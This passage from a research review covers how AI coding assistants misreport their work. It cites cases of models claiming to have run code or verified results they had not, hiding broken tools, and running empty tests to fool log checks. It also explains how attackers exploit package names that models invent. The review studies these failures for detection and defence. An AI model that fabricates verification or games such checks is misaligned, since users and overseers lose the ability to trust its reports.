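Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting training with a large reward for verified answers and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. They tried this on the harder logic puzzles with a final ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate. Three runs that started from a model already trained on verified answers never fell below 67% honest. Three runs trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

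Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training, could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. They call the result bluffing rather than ignorance because the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

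The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run. The training also rewarded the answer CORRECT without running any tests, although hidden tests could have checked it. Normal training does run tests, so the bluff earns a reward only on faulty programs that the tests miss, and better tests miss fewer. The experiments don't show how often a frontier model will bluff, but a developer can measure *p* and compare the two rewards before starting a training run.

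### Rewards for admitting doubt

One remedy for bluffing is to penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, but the maths condition shows how the penalty can be too large. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Bottman and Oblomkov's rule implies that, with a penalty above about 2.3, refusing every problem should score higher than answering every problem.

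The model kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3. At a penalty of about 9, training taught it to refuse nearly everything, and it answered no more than 3% of new problems. An ideal model would still have answered the problems it was at least 90% sure of. In a coding assistant, refusing this often would mean a warning on nearly every line.

Several groups have tried to get a more selective result. *TruthRL*, as described in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. *Reinforced Hesitation* trains a separate model for each of several penalties, which is awkward for coding because a wrong argument matters less in a throwaway script than in a payment system. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proposes a method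 with finer control over the confidence target, and reports that the method largely preserved the models' general abilities.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) estimates a model's confidence from the group of answers that GRPO already produces. It sorts the answers by meaning and bases the reward for abstaining on how well they agree. This suits questions on which a model's guesses vary. It would work less well for package names, because models often invent the same name repeatedly, and that agreement would look like high confidence.

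A model can also state its confidence as a number. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Damani and colleagues (2026) add a Brier score to the reward for a correct answer. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Overstating and understating confidence both lose reward, so blanket caution gains nothing. A coding agent could compare the stated number with the threshold from the calculation above and look up whatever falls below it. The threshold could then change from project to project without any retraining.

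The choice of training tasks also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse maths problems with no answer. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals. The equivalent for coding would be to include requests for functions that don't exist, or sessions where the documentation server is down.

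Most of this research on abstention uses questions with one known answer. A coding reply can contain dozens of claims, and the model may be sure of most of them, so answering only "I don't know" would leave out the parts it is sure of. A more useful reply would supply the code and say which details the model has not confirmed, such as the `merge_pages` argument. Rewarding such a reply requires a score for each claim, but a test suite gives one result for the whole program.

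### "I ran the tests"

A model can also skip a check and claim that it ran one. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce described many conversations in which o3 claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in those tests. In one, it said that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one possible cause was rewarding only final answers, which gives a model no reason to admit what it cannot do.

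Current coding agents do run tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable commands. The tasks asked for new tests, which made running them an obvious thing to do. In some of the companies' own measurements, false reports about checks have become less common but haven't disappeared.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, based on having the new model rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations. But in simulations of coding work inside the company, it took seriously unwanted actions more often, and OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not; the script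 just assigned the expected answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false claims about what they had done, which tools they had or what they had verified. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra. Because OpenAI selected difficult cases and left out the standard instructions meant to prevent deception, these ratios don't measure how often false claims occur in ordinary use. In simulated coding work, Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol did, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

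Many false reports follow a check that the agent did run. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and formatting problems, and filtered the output down to one line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later run found a formatting error. Of the 339 faulty claims in the collection, 21 misreported the result of a check.

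The command log is good evidence because the agent doesn't write it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* compares logs with final messages using only counts and fixed lists of phrases. It flags runs where the agent says tests pass without having run any, hides a destructive command, or edits files and then says almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 set-ups never did. Running one agent through the whole study cost about two dollars.

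A basic check of claims about testing needs three facts from the log: when the code last changed, when the tests last ran, and what the result was. If an agent runs the tests successfully, edits a function and then reports that all tests pass, the claim is unsupported because the agent hasn't tested the edited code. *AgentSWE* found a report like this from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose final file differed from every version it had run. In all nine unsupported reports on agents that the models had built or improved, the models claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record, so it makes sense for a reviewer with little time to check claims of success first.

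Reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable way to catch false reports. OpenAI describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable and that it would disclose this, but then presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that saw only the reasoning missed these cases. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed.

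OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut. A confession can reveal a shortcut that left no clear trace in the log, but the user still has to rely on the model's account. The log is better evidence of whether the model ran the tests.

The comparison with the log can also be used in training. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work, so that a model earns credit for honesty when it accurately reports an unfinished task, but not when it misreports a finished one. They would test such a score on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it hides real progress. The score for the work should be the same for all three, and only the accurate report should get a high score for honesty. Without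 the cautious report, the test would not show whether a model could get a high honesty score by claiming nothing.

They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Extending the earlier calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose again that answers from memory are right 95% of the time and that a real check lowers the reward by 0.1. An evaluator who likes confident reports adds 0.08 whenever the agent says it has tested its answer. If the agent says this but the log contains no test, it loses 0.2. The agent can also run an empty test, which lowers the reward by only 0.01 and reveals nothing about the answer. The numbers are invented for illustration.

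| What the agent does | Bonus, no log comparison, *c* = 0 | Bonus and log comparison, *c* = 0 | No bonus, log comparison, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory and claims no test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Answers from memory and claims a test | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Runs an empty test and reports it | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Runs a real check and reports it | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Without the log comparison, the false claim earns the most. Adding the comparison makes the false claim earn the least, but the empty test then earns the most, since the log shows that it ran. A real check earns the most only in the last column, where the evaluator gives no credit for mentioning a test and penalises wrong answers. Nobody has to judge whether the agent's own test was good, but the evaluator must be able to tell which answers are wrong.

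## Whether a package that exists is the right one and safe to install

A registry lookup shows only that a package name exists, so it accepts both the wrong `camelot` and an attacker's package. Gates and retraining use this lookup to test package names, and a model that checks its own work may stop once it finds an entry. Documentation tells you a little more because it describes what a package does. How much this matters depends on how often assistants get names wrong and who owns the wrong names.

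### Why attackers can predict invented names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Together the models produced 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

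Slopsquatting works because models often invent the same package names repeatedly, so an attacker can predict them. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, collects the nonexistent packages it keeps naming, and uploads malware under those names. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can upload packages to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The victim only has to ask a similar question later and run the install command the model suggests.

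Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names to catch people who mistype them, a practice called typosquatting. According to Hillah and colleagues, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" in April 2025 by combining "typosquatting" with "AI slop". *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), published the same month on the blog of the security company Socket, described the attack.

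An invented name can also spread after a model produces it only once. Another security company, Aikido, describes the npm name `react-codeshift`, which a model apparently invented in a set of instructions for coding agents. People copied the instructions, and the name reached 237 repositories before a researcher noticed and registered it. The package then kept getting a couple of downloads a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the instructions, but automated scanners may account for some of them.

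### Five newer models on the same questions

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow and half from a language model, and they were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. The November 2026 version of the study covers 199,840 replies and replaces all the earlier figures.

| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Replies with an invented name |
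|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the last because it declined, or gave no usable code, for 31.51% of the questions, and those replies contain no invented names. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less uniform naming gives models more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

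The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five models invented 104 of them. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but about 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering just a few of these shared names. An attacker can't register some of the names, because four begin with a prefix that npm reserves for the Ember project and PyPI bans certain names. Churilov thinks the models share these mistakes partly because they learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by its import name or a nickname.

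How often a model invents imports depends heavily on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented none on Hillah and colleagues' realistic tasks, but when they added 100 requests about obscure or made-up libraries, 24 of its answers contained an invented import. Many of those requests already included the invented name.

### How the first checker went wrong

Churilov's earlier versions used old package lists and miscounted import names, which made all five models look worse than they were. For the new version, Churilov used two methods to query each live registry in November 2026.

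Churilov checked each name by two methods. For PyPI, both used the registry's own interfaces, while for npm the second used a separate package database called deps.dev. Churilov counted a name as missing only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, the name was classed as unknown rather than invented.

Somebody may have registered a name between April, when the model invented it, and the check in November. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the reply, and still counted the name as invented if the package appeared later. Churilov also used a table of about 1,157 Python modules to remove import names, except those that a model had used at least once in an install command.

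Of the 2,464 names that reached the live check, 161 belonged to packages that had existed all along. The corrections lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. Import names too rare for the table still count as inventions, which inflates the rates. But the program that collected names skipped requirements files and newer installers such as uv, so it missed any invented names there. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training.

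### Agents that can look names up

Churilov did not test agents with registry access. An agent that runs `pip install` gets an error immediately if the package doesn't exist, so its finished code should contain fewer invented package names.

An early comparison weakly supports this. For *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to a set of models, then ran the ten tasks with the most invented package names by hand through Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The coding agents invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which had live web search and documentation lookups, invented even fewer, but still some. Some of its mistakes were names of JavaScript tools that it tried to use in Python. Picking the ten worst tasks exaggerates the improvement, because some of them would have gone better on a second attempt even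 without tools.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two much newer agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 tasks, three times each. The requests described a feature and left the choice of package to the agent. The study counted outdated versions instead of invented names. Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%.

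None of those outdated versions came from the Python or JavaScript tasks, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest version from the registry. GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds and tests, has no such command, and the agents wrote version numbers from memory. All 60 of those runs used outdated versions. Access to a registry seems to help most when the usual command checks it automatically. The result is weaker evidence about invented names, because each task was built around one of its registry's ten most downloaded packages, and models are unlikely to get those names wrong.

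An agent can also ignore the result of a lookup. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino asked ten models for the command to install a package, telling them that a teammate had recommended it. None of the 30 packages tested existed. The models gave the command for 0% to 87% of them without a lookup, and for 0% to 3% with one. In one of the two remaining failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the command even after a lookup showed that the name was not in the registry. Rubino was promoting the lookup tool and used only one wording of the question, so the percentages are weak evidence. But that failure is a good reason to use a hook that blocks the command, since the model can't override it.

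Many coding tasks don't require a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by five coding agents. Only 345, or 1.3%, added a package that the project didn't already use. But a pull request doesn't show packages that the agent installed and then removed, and those could already have run their code.

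None of these four studies measured how often a current agent with registry access invents package names in ordinary work. The problem may also affect the code repositories and add-on skills that agents fetch by name, as *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) argues.

### Who registers invented names

Most invented names stay unclaimed. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months. One package had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration alone doesn't prove an attack.

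An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented package names leads people to register them. The list of names that all five models had invented ended up in a public repository on 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov had sent it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket, and it remained accessible until November. In that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

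For a fairer comparison, Churilov matched published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names had been registered, but two of the 101 unpublished ones had. The 95% confidence interval for publication's effect on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. These results don't show that publication is safe, because the archived copy had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have known about it. A study this small could also reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

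At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. Thirteen are npm names that now lead to harmless placeholders. A plain lookup still finds these names, but attackers can't reuse them because npm controls them. The other ten are PyPI names whose packages are gone, and they are safe only if PyPI has blocked anyone from registering them again.

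As a rough estimate, suppose that 5% of package mentions are invented and that all invented names are equally common. If the one confirmed case was the only malicious package, about 2 mentions in 100,000 would have led to malware while it was online. If the 22 uninspected packages were all malicious too, about 50 in 100,000 would have. An attacker could exceed both rates by registering the invented names that models repeat most.

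### Why a flag is not proof

A model can also name a package that exists but is the wrong one. Raj and Sahu looked for such cases in *Names Can Hurt*, using small models of the kind people run on their own computers. They wrote 300 requests, ranging from routine data work to deliberate traps, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as a backup. Their program looked up each name on PyPI and passed the names it found to a classifier trained to recognise suspicious packages. The program flagged 179 of 823 names, counting repeats. Of those flagged, 89 were missing from PyPI and 90 were there.

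There is reason to doubt Raj and Sahu's conclusion that a lookup alone would catch only half of the bad recommendations, because 36 of their 90 flags are for `pil`, a name that correct programs can trigger. Programs that use Pillow, a popular image library, correctly contain the line `import PIL`, and the detector collected names from import lines as well as install commands. It used its table for converting import names to package names only when the lookup failed. PyPI has an entry called `pil`, so the lookup succeeded and a correct program would have been flagged.

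This order guarded against an attacker registering a package called `cv2`. A program that converted the name first would check the genuine `opencv-python` and never examine the attacker's package. It is better to treat import lines differently from lines that install packages, since an import line doesn't install anything.

The same distinction applies to `tabula`, which was flagged four times. `pip install tabula` is a mistake for someone who wants the PDF tool, but `import tabula` is correct, because `tabula-py` uses that name in code. The published counts don't separate installs from imports. The list also includes `camelot`, a real package, with a 95% estimated probability of being fake.

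The classifier based its verdicts mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether its page links to GitHub. PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to a project's administrators, so this count is often zero for good packages. Raj and Sahu warn that their detector will wrongly flag new packages for months after release, and they have not audited the flagged ones by hand. Such a flag is a reason to look at the package before installing it.

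### Age, advisories, waiting periods and allowlists

Several checks go further than confirming that a package exists. The table shows how each would treat three kinds of bad package and which good packages it would delay.

| Check | Malware uploaded this morning | Malware uploaded last year, still unreported | Honest package for a different job | Good packages it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Very few, if it converts import names |
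| Age and author details | Flags, if details are missing | Accepts | Accepts, unless new | New projects with sparse pages |
| Malware advisories | Accepts until someone reports it | Accepts | Accepts | Very few |
| Seven-day wait | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts, unless new | New releases, including urgent fixes |
| Allowlist | Rejects | Rejects, unless a reviewer missed it | Rejects, unless another project needed it | Everything nobody has reviewed |

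Hillah and colleagues tried rules based on a package's age and author details. One rule flags a package if it appeared within the last 180 days and has no author listed, so an attacker can escape it by filling in an author's name. In 1,734 answers, the rules added ten flags to those from the registry lookup, all for two real packages that the requests had named. The researchers did not judge either package malicious. They gave each flag a 30% probability of being a real problem, based on engineering experience, not measurement, and they recommend sending such cases to a person instead of blocking them.

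Malware advisories cause fewer false alarms because somebody has already identified the package as malicious. Sharma and colleagues describe two tools that use them, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which intercept an install command and block any package listed in a malware database. These tools can't protect people who install a malicious package before anyone has reported it.

Checking advisories about ordinary security flaws can prevent a more common mistake, choosing a vulnerable version of the right package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined package versions that agents and people had added to popular projects. Agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%, although the two groups may have worked on different tasks. A fixed version was already available for 87% of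 the vulnerable versions the agents chose.

A waiting period, or cooldown, blocks any release younger than a set age so others have time to find malware in it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm let developers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release. In 2025 and 2026, installers including npm, pnpm and uv added waiting periods for security.

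There is good evidence that waiting before installing a new release works against malware that people find quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. These seem to be mainly malicious updates to established packages, which users and security companies watch. A squatted name may attract no attention until a model recommends it, so a week's wait could be much less effective against squatted packages.

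The same study examined a rule in pnpm that refuses a release if the evidence of where it came from is weaker than for an earlier release. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would not have stopped. These counts assume that none of the malicious releases carried such evidence. The rule also blocked some legitimate installations, and it can't check the first release of a squatted package, which has no earlier release for comparison.

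An allowlist, which permits only approved packages, gives the strongest protection. It also rejects the most good packages, but this may be tolerable because agents rarely add new ones. In Twist and Zhang's sample, at most 345 of 26,760 pull requests would have needed an approval. The variety of packages is a harder problem, since those requests made 2,128 additions covering 1,119 different packages, too many for a short allowlist. Reviewers would have to examine many unfamiliar packages, and a hurried review may add little to a registry lookup.

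### Checks inside coding assistants

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to run such checks as hooks in the coding assistants Claude Code and OpenCode. When an agent is about to save a file that lists the project's packages, YUL looks each one up. If a package doesn't exist or the stated version excludes the latest release, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent a correction. When the agent first chose an outdated version, it ended on the latest one in 39 of 42 runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

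Sometimes the older version was the right choice. Both agents picked an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on an old version of Java, and an old release of a Go package because the machine couldn't run newer releases. A rule that always requires the latest version would reject these choices.

The rule also conflicts with a waiting period. If a package gets a new version this morning, YUL rejects a request for the previous version, while a one-day wait rejects the new one. Sharma and colleagues are concerned about known flaws in old releases, whereas supporters of waiting want to avoid malware in new ones. A reasonable compromise is to install the newest version that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for releases that fix a known vulnerability.

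In 11 runs, DeepSeek flagged YUL's hook message as a possible manipulation attempt because it named versions newer than the model's training data. In one case it wrote that version 7 of a tool "doesn't exist", although it did. Opus applied the same suggestions without flagging them. Claude Code labels the messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as the user's own, while OpenCode presented them as unexplained error messages. The hook can block a bad change even if the model rejects its message, but the model has to accept the message for a good change to replace it.

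YUL does no more than a lookup to establish who published a package. It accepts the latest release of a squatted package and doesn't check install commands that specify no version. The hook in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* checks for more, including misspelled names, untrusted sources and known vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues report that it stopped 10 of 11 test attacks.

### Whether the package does the job

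Age checks, advisories and waiting periods would all let the wrong `camelot` through, because it is a legitimate package with nothing suspicious about it. To catch this mistake, a tool has to compare the package with the task.

Djire and colleagues devised a score for this, called package utility. They wrote each test request from the description of a real package, then built a reference set from that package and the ones with the most similar descriptions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's suggestions that belong to the reference set. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference set that the model suggested. The score is

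2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For example, if a model suggests four packages and two of them are in a reference set of ten, then *P* is 0.5, *R* is 0.2 and the score is about 0.29. A model that suggests nothing scores zero, so it can't get a high score just by avoiding invented names. The score is only an approximation, because similar descriptions don't guarantee that two packages can do the same work.

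An assistant could make a similar comparison before it installs anything. In the `camelot` example, the package's PyPI page would show the mismatch. A tool could also download the package without running it and search for the `read_pdf` function that the assistant's code calls. Both checks work well against honest mistakes but offer little protection against an attacker, who can write a suitable description and include a function with the right name.

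### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is how often a current agent with registry access, doing ordinary work, installs a package that exists but is wrong. Researchers could log every installation, including those the agent later reverses, and have people judge whether each package was safe and suited to the task. Running each policy on the same log would show how many bad packages it stops and how many good ones it rejects.

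Such a study has to be large if mistakes are rare. When *n* installations include no wrong package, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of mistakes is about 3/*n*. To show that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 installations without a mistake. At the number of new packages per pull request that Twist and Zhang found, 30,000 new packages would take about 377,000 pull requests. The collection they sampled contains almost a million, but its agents date from 2025 and it omits installations that left no trace.

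A test with planted cases could be much smaller. Singla and colleagues propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark in which some tasks need a new package, some need one the project already has, and some need none. An agent would get each task both with and without the project's rules on packages, to distinguish following a rule from choosing well unprompted. The benchmark doesn't include lookalike packages, but researchers could put harmless ones in a private copy of a registry and count how often agents install them. If agents reliably avoided the lookalikes after reading the packages' pages, that would support teaching them to check, but if they still installed convincing ones, there would be a much stronger case for allowlists and waiting periods enforced from outside the agent.

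## Whether code that passes its tests is correct

Code can be wrong even when the right package is installed. Tests show whether it works on the inputs they try, but passing them is only some evidence that it works on other inputs.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the assistant writes this:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
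```

The function sorts the numbers in ascending order and returns the last but one.

| Input | Right answer | Function returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| 10, 40, 20, 30 | 30 | 30 | Pass |
| −5, −1, −3 | −3 | −3 | Pass |
| 7, 7, 4 | 4 | 7 | Fail |

The function never removes duplicates, so it fails whenever the largest number appears twice. The first three lists contain no duplicates, so the function passes those tests and would pass a hundred more like them. The number of tests matters less than whether they cover the ways the code could go wrong.

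If the user had left out the word "distinct", the fourth test would be disputable. Many people would say that the second-largest number in 7, 7, 4 is 7, so a test that required 4 would reject a reasonable function. Test suites produce both false acceptances and false rejections, and making a test stricter can replace a false acceptance with a false rejection.

### Why a repeated mistake is worse than noise

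In reinforcement learning, every false acceptance rewards a mistake, but some patterns of error do more harm than others. Suppose a checker's verdict is wrong 15% of the time, at random and independently for each attempt. A correct program earns an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.15, so over many attempts training still favours the correct program. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which random error rates of up to 15% did little damage.

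The buggy `second_largest` passes the first three tests on every attempt, so it gets the same reward of 1 as a correct function, and more attempts will never distinguish the two. Suppose that two of eight attempts contain this bug and the other six crash. Only the two buggy programs get a reward, so the update makes the bug more likely. In Zhang's experiments, in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed a fuller set.

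There was good reason to expect such errors to cause problems. Zhang also cites Egashira and colleagues (2026), who deliberately made arithmetic training consistently accept some wrong answers as correct. Depending on the pattern of the errors, the models stopped improving or their performance collapsed.

### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang measured what happens when the errors come from a test suite that people actually use for training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, recording the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

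Each of the ten runs trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks from MBPP. Five runs rewarded a program for passing the task's original tests, about 3 on average. The other five rewarded it for passing only the extra tests from MBPP+, a stricter version of the benchmark with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The two groups had matching random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

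Zhang then tested the models on 292 tasks that they had not trained on, scoring the answers with extra tests only. The models trained on the stricter tests passed 0.20 percentage points more often. The 95% upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both kinds of training had improved the model by about 2 points.

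The weak tests made the model look better than it was. Its average reward during training was 8.37 points higher than with the strict tests, but almost none of that advantage appeared on new tasks.

The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Because the extra tests contain mistakes too, Zhang examined all of these programs under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task didn't allow or a time limit. This part of the study was exploratory, and the result depends on the rules. The first version of the rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. The wrong programs cluster in a few tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%.

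The models were rewarded for more than 1,300 wrong programs, but this hardly made them worse. Zhang explains that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. The share of false acceptances was as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models produced mostly the same wrong outputs as the trained ones. On the task with the most false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one trick.

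An audit that took little compute could have predicted which tasks the errors would occur on. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each task, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated what share of them failed the extra tests. The correlation between this share and the share of false acceptances during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Fixing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

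Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other models and named one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, in advance as the decisive replication.

| Model | Correlation with the audit | Excess of false acceptances on flagged tasks | Share of them verified as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.78% |

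The upper bound on the overall loss stayed below 1.5 points for both models. The last figure for Llama is the least reliable, because Zhang checked those programs less thoroughly. Longer runs of 800 steps showed no increase in false acceptances for either model, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

Averages can hide harm on some kinds of task, and the evidence for such harm is mixed. On new tasks whose original tests were weak, Qwen scored 1.60 points lower after training on the weak tests than after training on the strict ones, but DeepSeek scored 1.39 points higher.

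The models were tiny by current standards, the programs were short, and the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points. A more capable model working on a longer task has more ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Results from a harder kind of programming are less reassuring. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that other groups had specialised in Triton, a language for writing fast code for graphics processors. Both failed to do the required work in Triton more often than the general models they came from. Only one had been trained with reinforcement learning, so test-based rewards can't be the whole explanation. Woo and colleagues' own model, which had to pass several further checks to earn a reward, made far fewer of these errors.

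### What audits of larger benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real issues, mostly bug reports, in open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch, a change to the project's code, and solves the task if the patch passes the project's tests. Developers use the benchmark to compare models and use similar tasks to train them.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong patch. For 49 of the tasks, a model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. In most attempts, the model had part of the reference fix, the one the project had adopted. Rajan ran each passing patch beside the reference fix and counted a task as vulnerable if the two behaved differently.

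| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with any difference | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Zhang quotes a range of 25% to 28.5% from it. Rajan later found that 3 of the 14 tasks behind that number had accepted only the correct fix. The corrected figures depend on the attacker, as the table shows, and on what counts as wrong. A patch that differs from the reference in a case the issue doesn't cover may still be a good fix. All 49 tasks come from only two projects.

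These rates apply to tests under attack. To measure how often wrong patches pass in normal use, Rajan examined 873 patches used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% gave a different result from the reference in a case that the issue described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the models' judgments. The share was 5.4% in a second training set, measured by the same procedure, and 2.3% in a newer set from Nvidia, measured by a similar one.

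Estimates of how often passing benchmark runs are wrong vary far more. *TestJack* (2026) describes a method that writes new tests for each passing patch, aimed at requirements the patch may have missed. According to Rajan, the method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of the passing runs on DeepSWE, one of the five. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

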